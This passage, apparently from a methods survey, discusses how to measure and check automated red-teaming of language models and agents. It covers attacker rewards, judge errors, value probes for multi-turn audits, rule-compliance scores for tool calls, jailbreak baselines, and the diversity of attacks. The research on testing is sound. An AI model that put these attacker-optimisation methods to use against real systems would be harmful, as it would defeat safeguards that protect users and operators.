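What a grade measures may matter more than how fine-grained it is. *Red-Bandit* (2025) compared scoring the attacker's prompts, the target's replies, and both, and concluded that scoring prompts alone was the best choice overall. A prompt-only reward can be useful in training, but it can't establish that a run failed, because it doesn't measure what the target did.

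### Credit for the wrong goal

Liu and colleagues distinguish two ways a reward can mislead the attacker. The attempt may not meet the conditions of the test, or the judge may credit a failure other than the one being tested.

The first problem arises when the attacker must write an input containing a given piece of personal data, and the target is a detector that should find it. If the data is missing, the detector reports nothing, which looks like a successful attack. Any attempt in which a direct match can't find the data therefore gets zero reward. Liu and colleagues tested more flexible checkers on 800 inputs written by the attacker. An earlier language-model checker wrongly reported the data as present in 13.5 per cent of the inputs that lacked it. Claude Opus 4.8, a large language model from Anthropic, did so in 3 per cent, and Jev, a smaller model built to make decisions instead of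 writing text, in 2.5 per cent.

For the second problem, they compared cheaper judges' verdicts with those Opus had already given. Precision is the share of a judge's reported breaks that Opus also reported, and recall is the share of Opus's reported breaks that the judge also reported.

| Judge | Agreement with Opus | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 80.3% | 98.9% | 66.5% |
| Laya, before training on Opus's verdicts | 52.7% | 26.3% | 66.5% |
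| Laya, after training on them | 92.3% | 80.7% | 84.0% |
| CLM-8B | 69.3% | 66.8% | 90.0% |

The rows aren't directly comparable. The printed percentages imply that Opus reported a break in about 57 per cent of the replies used to test Jev and CLM-8B, but only about 21 per cent of those used for Laya. A judge that always answered "no break" would therefore agree with Opus on about 79 per cent of Laya's replies and about 43 per cent of Jev's.

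Agreement with Opus also doesn't show that a judge is right, because Opus makes mistakes. Liu and colleagues found 274 replies that Opus had counted as breaks although its own written reasons suggested a different kind of bad behaviour. One of the researchers read all 274 and confirmed that the attacker had not achieved the intended goal in any of them. Jev correctly rejected 223 of these replies, or 81.4 per cent. The other judges weren't tested on them.

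A judge that rejected everything would score 100 per cent on the 274 replies, so the result is informative only alongside Jev's recall. That recall may be an underestimate, because Jev is marked wrong whenever it correctly rejects one of Opus's mistakes. Laya, by contrast, learned to agree with Opus, so it may also have learned to give credit for the wrong goal.

These tests can't show how often Opus credits the wrong goal, because Liu and colleagues picked the 274 cases for looking suspicious. They also had only one reviewer, and all the data came from one financial company. Because the tests used saved replies, they don't show whether an attacker trained with a different judge would find more real failures. Liu and colleagues add that a wrongly credited goal may come up again in later rounds, so a single mistake could lead the search to spend more attempts on that goal.

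A tester can estimate the danger before training starts. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studied a model trained to satisfy a judge, and checked the results against correct answers that neither the model nor the judge could see. Its risk score is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts times the share of all answers that are wrong. In red teaming, the second share corresponds to the share of attempts that don't produce the failure. When failures are rare, that share is close to 1, so the risk depends almost entirely on how often the judge credits one of these attempts.

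### Scoring a conversation by where it is heading

Some failures appear only after several turns of conversation, so a search must decide which unfinished conversations to continue. It can score each one by what the agent has done so far, or by what the agent is likely to do next.

Jao and Lampinen (2026), in *Value Probes*, take the second approach. They treat an audit as a tree in which each branch is a different way of continuing the conversation. After the audit, a judge gives every turn a score r from 0 to 1 for how strongly the target shows the unwanted behaviour. The value of a turn is then

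V = r + 0.9 × (value of what follows),

where "what follows" is either the average or the highest value among the continuations that the audit tried. The last turn's value is just its own score.

For example, one conversation might score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 over three turns while another scores 0.3 every time. After the first turn, a search that uses only the current score would continue the second conversation. Calculated backwards from the last turn, the values are 0.9, 1.01 and 1.01 for the first conversation and 0.3, 0.57 and 0.81 for the second. A search that compares the first-turn values, 1.01 and 0.81, would therefore continue the first conversation, which leads to the serious failure.

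During a search, the later scores don't exist yet, so the tester has to predict the value. Jao and Lampinen use a linear probe, a weighted sum of the target model's internal activations, and fit its weights to values from earlier audits. The probe takes almost no extra computation because the target computes the activations anyway, but the tester needs access to the model's internals.

They tested the probes on three sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, running ten audits for each of 18 unwanted behaviours. The search kept four conversations at a time. An auditor model proposed two next messages for each, the target replied, and the search kept four of the eight resulting conversations. They compared this search with Petri, a standard auditing tool in which the auditor decides when to go back and try another branch, and gave both the same number of tokens. The table gives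 the highest judge score in an audit, averaged over the behaviours.

| How the search chose | 4 billion parameters | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri's auditor | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Four of the eight at random | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Probe for the average value | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Probe for the highest value | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Forecast by Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

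About two-thirds of the gain over Petri came from keeping several conversations going, since choosing among them at random still did much better than Petri. The probes added another 0.06 to 0.10 and did about as well as Opus, which needed 288 extra calls per audit.

Jao and Lampinen asked Opus to predict how strongly the target would show the behaviour in the coming turns. Every informed method in the comparison used a forecast, and none ranked conversations only by what had already happened. The experiment therefore shows that a forecast beats a random choice, but it doesn't test whether a forecast beats a score of the conversation so far.

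The value also differs from the final result because it adds up scores over time, while the result is the single highest score. A conversation that scores 0.3 for six turns has a starting value of 1.41. One that scores 0.1 for five turns and then 0.9 has a starting value of only 0.94, although its peak is three times as high. The same conflict arises in physical systems between a time integral and the worst moment. Taking the highest of many scores is also sensitive to any turn that the judge scored too high.

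A well-behaved model produces few failures to train probes on, so Jao and Lampinen also trained probes on audits of the smallest model and used them on larger ones. On the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, these probes did as well as the ones trained on the target's own audits. On Gemma 4, a newer 31-billion-parameter model, they reached 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random choice.

### Rules and timing over tool calls

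Temporal logic is also the most common language for stating requirements on agents, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to verify them. One example requirement forbids access to data in any state where the agent hasn't proved its identity. The survey's formulas for agents evaluate to true or false, and it associates STL's graded scores with physical systems and robots.

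Elkoussy and Perez turn such rules into a number by giving each rule a weight:

compliance = 1 − (weight of the broken rules / weight of all the rules).

They used this score as half of the reward for training a 4-billion-parameter model to follow procedures. The other half measured the answer's correctness and the run's similarity to a correct one. On new versions of the training tasks, compliance rose from 0.56 to 0.85 and correct answers from 4.8 to 67.5 per cent. They didn't train a model with a pass/fail version of the reward, so the result doesn't show how much the grading contributed.

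If the requirement is that the agent obeys every rule, the weighted sum cannot guide a search among passing runs, because they all have a compliance of 1. The score varies only among runs that have already failed. The gear conditions in the transmission car gave similarly flat scores. The weighted sum would give more guidance for a failure that requires breaking several rules together.

The similarity score suggests another measure. Elkoussy and Perez count the changes needed to turn one run into another. Calling the same tool with different arguments counts as 0.5, and a different, missing or additional call counts as 1. A tester could count the changes needed to turn a passing run into a failing one, which would apply the original definition of robustness to tool calls. But for simple rules, this measure would barely vary between passing runs. If the agent must never pay without approval,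 one change is enough to make a run fail, whether it contains an approved payment (delete the approval) or neither approval nor payment (add a payment).

Timing can supply some of the missing variation. Zhang and Yang use a score called leak velocity, in which an item that leaks at the agent's action number n contributes

1 − log n / log(n + 1).

Each private item contributes 1 if it leaks at the first action, 0.37 at the second and 0.10 at the fifth, and the score is the average over all private items. If an item that never leaks contributes zero, a run that leaks one of two items immediately scores 0.5, while a run that leaks both at the second action scores 0.37. A fast partial leak can therefore score higher than a slower complete one. All runs without a leak still score zero, so the score cannot guide the search among them. Zhang and Yang's search also relies on trying many instructions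 in parallel and on a language model that reads the full runs.

Many recorded runs don't hold enough information to check rules about history or timing. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed runs from three public collections through a program that checks temporal logic. The collections rarely record approvals, and without them a rule such as "no payment without prior approval" flags every payment. They also never record the time of an action, so delays and durations can't be measured in seconds. A tester who wants such measures has to log approvals and times when the agent runs.

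### Lessons from physical systems

Red-teaming experiments have tested two of the lessons from physical systems: a graded score can guide a search better than pass/fail, and the rule for combining scores changes what the search targets. The evidence that a sum can hide a missing condition comes from training on medical questions, so applying it to red teaming is an inference, though a fairly direct one. Carrying min/max semantics over from physical systems to language-model runs is further from being tested. *Confidence over Time* (2026) applies these semantics to a model's confidence at each reasoning step, but it does so to judge how far to trust the answer rather than to search for failures.

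Smoothing probably matters less for agents. An attacker trained on groups of attempts needs the scores within a group to differ, but it doesn't need the slope of the score. A minimum with kinks therefore works as well as a smooth one if it gives the attempts different scores. To make scores differ within a group, *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends rewards that vary with quality and keep partial credit.

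The scale problem, however, should carry over. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the units of the total reward, but only after its parts have been combined. If a judge scored actions from 0 to 10 and omissions from 0 to 1, the action score would dominate their sum. Even on a common scale, a judge might use the whole range for one condition and only the middle for the other.

A tester could also work on the invented failure one condition at a time, first searching for runs in which the action score reaches 0.5, then comparing only those runs by their omission scores. A more flagrant action could then no longer make up for an honest report. As in the physical version, this would work only if the agent takes the forbidden action often enough to leave runs to compare.

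## Checking what the search found and what it missed

A search may report a list of failures or none at all. Some of the reports may be mistaken, many may be duplicates, and the search may have missed whole kinds of failure.

### Confirming each reported failure

The first check is for false alarms. In a physical system, a program can do this by evaluating the true-or-false specification on every reported run. This catches errors from smoothing and unsound measures, and it determines whether runs that score exactly zero violate the specification.

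For a language model, people should label the reported runs without seeing the judge's verdict. This matters most when failures are rare, as a formula from Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, shows. If a judge detects a share d of the real failures and wrongly flags a share w of the other runs, then on average

reported rate = d × true rate + w × (1 − true rate).

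Suppose the judge detects 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other runs. If 1 per cent of runs fail, it flags about 5.9 per cent of all runs, and 85 per cent of those flags are false alarms.

A judge's error rates can also change from one set of runs to the next. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge classifies 80 per cent of each system's runs correctly. But it reports failure rates of 60 and 46 per cent, because it raises more false alarms on the first system and misses more failures on the second. Testers should therefore label a sample of runs from every search they compare, including runs the judge passed, since checking only the reported failures can't reveal the failures it missed.

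People should also check the requirement. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten "harmful" prompts about political activities in a published test set and found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

A second model can review more runs than people can, but its reviews are weaker evidence. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a red-teaming system in which a challenger model writes tests, a target model answers them and a judge model scores the answers. Six other models reviewed 282 verdicts from a run in which Kimi K2.6 played all three roles. They agreed with the pass/fail verdict in 98.9 per cent of reviews. That figure includes easy passes, and all the reviewers were language models, which may share blind spots.

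### Comparing with random search and a pass/fail score

The next mistake is to credit the graded measure with failures that any search would have found. Comparing the guided search with a random search that has the same inputs and budget shows how much the guided search adds as a whole. To isolate what the grading adds, the same optimiser can be run with a pass/fail score.

For language models, the simplest random baseline is to ask the same question repeatedly. An earlier study compared 17 jailbreaks, which are ways of rewriting a prompt to get past a model's refusals. It gave each jailbreak about 50 attempts per prompt but tried the unaltered prompts only once. On the model Llama 2 7B Chat, the best jailbreak succeeded on 88 per cent of prompts, compared with 31 per cent for the unaltered prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unaltered prompts 50 attempts each, at a setting that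 makes answers more random, and 83 per cent succeeded at least once. They used a different judge, so the comparison with 88 per cent is approximate, but most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage came from the extra attempts.

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1 per cent, 392 attempts give a 98 per cent chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because one published method took the best of that many responses. Its reported success rate was 89 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for a rival method that had a single response.

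A random baseline should also generate its tests in the same way as the guided search. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 47 confirmed failures for guided search and 5 for random generation with the same number of queries. But the random generator assembled prompts from templates and word sequences, while the guided search used a language model to write them. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the scores and how much came from better-written prompts. A language model that wrote new tests without seeing any scores would make a fairer baseline.

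### Searching again with a second measure

A measure can cause the search to miss a whole kind of failure. Repeating the search with a second measure can reveal this if the tester compares the failures themselves, not just their number. For the car with limits on speed and engine speed, two searches might each report 20 failures, but one may have found only violations of the speed limit and the other only violations of the engine speed limit.

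Each measure needs several searches, because results can differ even between searches that use the same measure. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker model three times with the same pass/fail reward. At the end, attacks framed as fiction or hypothetical questions made up 79, 63 and 32 per cent of the successes in the three runs. If two measures had only one run each, a difference of that size between them would be weak evidence that the choice of measure caused it.

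When only the second search finds a failure, the tester can score the runs that led up to it with the first measure. If those scores rise on the way to the failure, the first measure was steering the first search away from it. If they fall steadily, the first search may just have been unlucky or run out of budget.

Two measures can miss the same failures, as min/max and additive scores do in the two-input system with the misleading slope, so agreement between their results doesn't prove that no failures are left.

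### How far a judge changes the search

In red teaming, changing the judge also changes the measure. Zhang, Lv and colleagues tested this by using seven models as challengers and judges in every combination, always with Kimi K2.6 as the target. They also had each judge score Kimi's answers to a fixed set of stored prompts. The table gives the percentage of tests that each judge counted as failures, for the fixed set and three of the seven challengers.

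| Tests written by | Claude | DeepSeek | Gemini | GLM | GPT | Grok | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No challenger (fixed set) | 4.1 | 0 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.1 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 12.7 | 11.4 | 9.0 | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.3 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 26.4 | 24.3 | 19.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.7 | 73.7 | 77.0 | 41.7 | 51.0 | 67.7 | 66.0 |

On the fixed answers, the failure rate ranged from 0 to 5.5 per cent depending on the judge, a difference of about four cases. In the adaptive search with GPT-5.5 as challenger, it ranged from 27.7 to 77.0 per cent. A judge's strictness on the fixed answers didn't predict its effect on the search. With DeepSeek as judge, the failure rate was 0 on the fixed answers and 73.7 per cent in the search, while with Claude it was 4.1 and 27.7 per cent.

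The judge's feedback helps choose later tests, so different judges lead the search to different tests. This may explain only part of the difference in failure rates. Nearly all the fixed answers were passes, whereas the adaptive tests may have produced more borderline answers, on which judges disagree more. To separate the two effects, all seven judges could score the saved answers from all seven searches. If they agreed on those answers, the difference in failure rates would come from the choice of tests.

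Zhang, Lv and colleagues attribute 73.9 per cent of the variation across the 49 combinations to the challenger, 5.6 per cent to the judge and 20.5 per cent to the pairing. These shares depend heavily on GPT-5.5, by far the most effective challenger. Without its seven runs, the same calculation gives about 40 per cent for the challenger, 22 for the judge and 38 for the pairing. Each combination had only one run, so the pairing's share also includes chance variation.

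### Sorting failures by what broke and when

A long list of failures may contain only one kind of failure. *Counterexample Classification against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sorts counterexamples automatically. The program derives simpler formulas from the specification. A run that violates any of these formulas also violates the whole specification. The program then checks which of the formulas each counterexample violates.

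One requirement is that the transmission car's speed stay below 90 and its engine speed below 4,000 rpm for 30 seconds. Of 30 counterexamples, two broke only the speed limit, six broke only the engine limit, and the other 22 broke both. An engineer who saw only the six engine-only counterexamples might never look for a fault in the speed control.

To sort failures by time, the program splits the period at some moment t and looks for a value of t that makes the run fit a pattern. In one test, the requirement was that a fuel mixture stay near its target for 10 seconds at some point. In 11 of 30 counterexamples, the error was too high first and too low later. None fitted only the reverse order. With 30 random counterexamples, failures that fit only the reverse order could still make up nearly 10 per cent of the total. The program may also miss a pattern because its optimiser stops looking for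 t after a fixed number of tries.

Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues used random inputs, so their results don't show how a violation measure changes the mix of failures. They say falsification mostly ignores the diversity of counterexamples, and propose adding their classification to the search loop in future work. Until then, a tester could classify the failures first, then run a separate search for each missing kind, using that kind's simpler formula as the specification.

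### Many variants of one failure

Red-teaming searches often add up the scores of all their findings. A reworded copy of an old attack then adds as much to the total as a new attack with the same score, so the total can grow without the tester learning anything new.

Wei and colleagues guard against this with two constraints on the set of attacks. One sets a minimum for how much the attacks differ from each other. The other requires successful attacks in at least 80 per cent of six categories, such as leaking data and misusing tools, which means at least five of the six. The researchers removed each constraint in turn.

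| Search | Confirmed failures | Categories with a failure | New attack patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both constraints | 47 | 6 of 6 | 12 |
| No diversity constraint | 39 | 4 of 6 | 6 |
| No coverage constraint | 44 | 2 of 6 | 10 |

Without the coverage constraint, the count fell by only three, but four categories disappeared. Reporting only the totals would make the two searches look almost equal. Coverage is a weak test, though, since one failure is enough to cover a category.

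Attackers can narrow their methods during training as well. In Tava's three runs, first-try success rose from between 0 and 4 per cent to between 58 and 81 per cent. The average difference in meaning between attacks written for the same goal fell to between 60 and 64 per cent of its starting value. The attacks also grew longer during training, and longer attacks tend to look more alike on this measure. Among attacks of similar length, the difference fell to between 67 and 72 per cent of its starting value. Tava didn't train an attacker with a different reward, so the experiment doesn't show that the reward caused the narrowing. In two of the runs, variety rose at first, so an early check would have missed the narrowing.

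Scores for individual attacks can't reveal this narrowing, because every copy of a good attack scores well. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the narrowing shows only in a measure of the whole set of attacks.

### Adding variety to the objective

One remedy is to train the attacker to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its score, as *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) does, instead of training it to maximise the average score. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.8, an attacker that maximises the average will always choose the first, while one that samples proportionally will choose it 53 per cent of the time.

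Another remedy is to reward particular kinds of variety. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) made a 154-cell grid from 14 kinds of harm and 11 styles of attack. They trained four attackers and rewarded them for harmful replies that matched an assigned cell. During training, they also saved the best attacks for each cell separately, so strong attacks in one cell couldn't push out weaker ones elsewhere.

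They compared this method with GFlowNets, an existing version of proportional sampling, and with attackers trained only on harmfulness. The table gives the range across three target models. Its last column is the reported total of the best scores divided by the number of filled cells.

| Training method | Cells filled | Average best score in filled cells |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness only | 58–68% | 0.72–0.78 |
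| GFlowNets | 74–80% | 0.67–0.82 |
| Grid-based variety | 96–98% | 0.62–0.86 |

The grid method filled many more cells at a similar average score. But a filled cell isn't necessarily a failure, because even a low-scoring attack can fill it.

The result also depends on the model that sorts attacks into styles. When another model re-sorted the saved attacks, the grid method's total score fell by 2 to 10 per cent, but it kept its lead on all three targets. Re-sorting can't show whether a search with the second model would have found different attacks. A grid also encourages only the kinds of variety its designers thought of.

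### Flat and saturated scores in the log

Testers can use the search log to check whether the measure guided the search at all. If nearly all runs have the same score, finding no failures is little more informative than finding none in an unguided search. For an attacker trained on groups of attempts, the useful figure is the share of groups in which the attempts' scores differ. In Tava's experiment, this share rose from 39 to 89 per cent as successes became more common.

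A score can also reach its ceiling and stop showing differences. By the end of Tava's training, at least one of eight attempts succeeded for every goal in all three runs. That measure could no longer distinguish between the runs, although their first-try success rates were 58, 73 and 81 per cent. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues don't compare methods by their highest harmfulness score, which is close to 1 as soon as any attack succeeds.

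### Why a success rate is not a failure rate

A guided search runs more of its tests where it has already found high scores. In a 99-round run described by Zhang, Lv and colleagues, the first 12 rounds tested each of 12 risk categories once and found no failures. The first failure came in round 13, and 58 of the last 87 tests went to two categories.

Suppose a model fails 40 per cent of tests of one kind and 1 per cent of all others. A search that draws 90 per cent of its tests from the first kind will report a failure rate of about 36 per cent. If only 1 per cent of users' requests are of that kind, the failure rate in use is about 1.4 per cent. Users' requests could also trigger a kind of failure that the search never tested for, in which case the true rate might be higher than the reported one.

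A failure rate can be stable and still depend on the judge. In the *CART* experiment with GPT-5.5 as challenger, the seven cumulative failure rates each changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points over the last 60 of 285 tests. The rates still differed widely between judges, although the target model was the same throughout. More tests made each rate steadier but didn't bring the rates closer together.

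An empty result is just as hard to interpret. When 1 per cent of inputs failed in the two-input system, most min/max searches found no failures in 1,000 simulations. A set of 1,000 randomly chosen inputs would miss every failure only about once in 23,000 tries.

To estimate how often a system fails in use, testers need a separate random sample of inputs that resemble real use. If none of n such runs fails, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Uniformly random throttle settings don't qualify, because they don't resemble real driving.

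### What to report about the measure

Chouldechova and colleagues found that red-teaming papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. Readers can seldom correct such problems later unless the researchers kept detailed logs. A report should therefore publish or keep every scored run, and state:

- the exact specification, who or what gave the final verdict, and how often that verdict was wrong on labelled runs from the same search;
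- the formula for the measure, including units, scaling, constants and how it combines conditions and moments, or the judge's model version and instructions;
- the input ranges, optimiser, budget, stopping rule and number of repeats;
- how many attempts each goal had, and whether one success was enough;
- the results of random search and a pass/fail score with the same budget;
- the number of distinct kinds of failure as well as the total, with the rule for deciding that two failures are the same;
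- the share of runs with identical scores or scores at the limit of the scale;
- for any failure rate, the population of inputs it describes.
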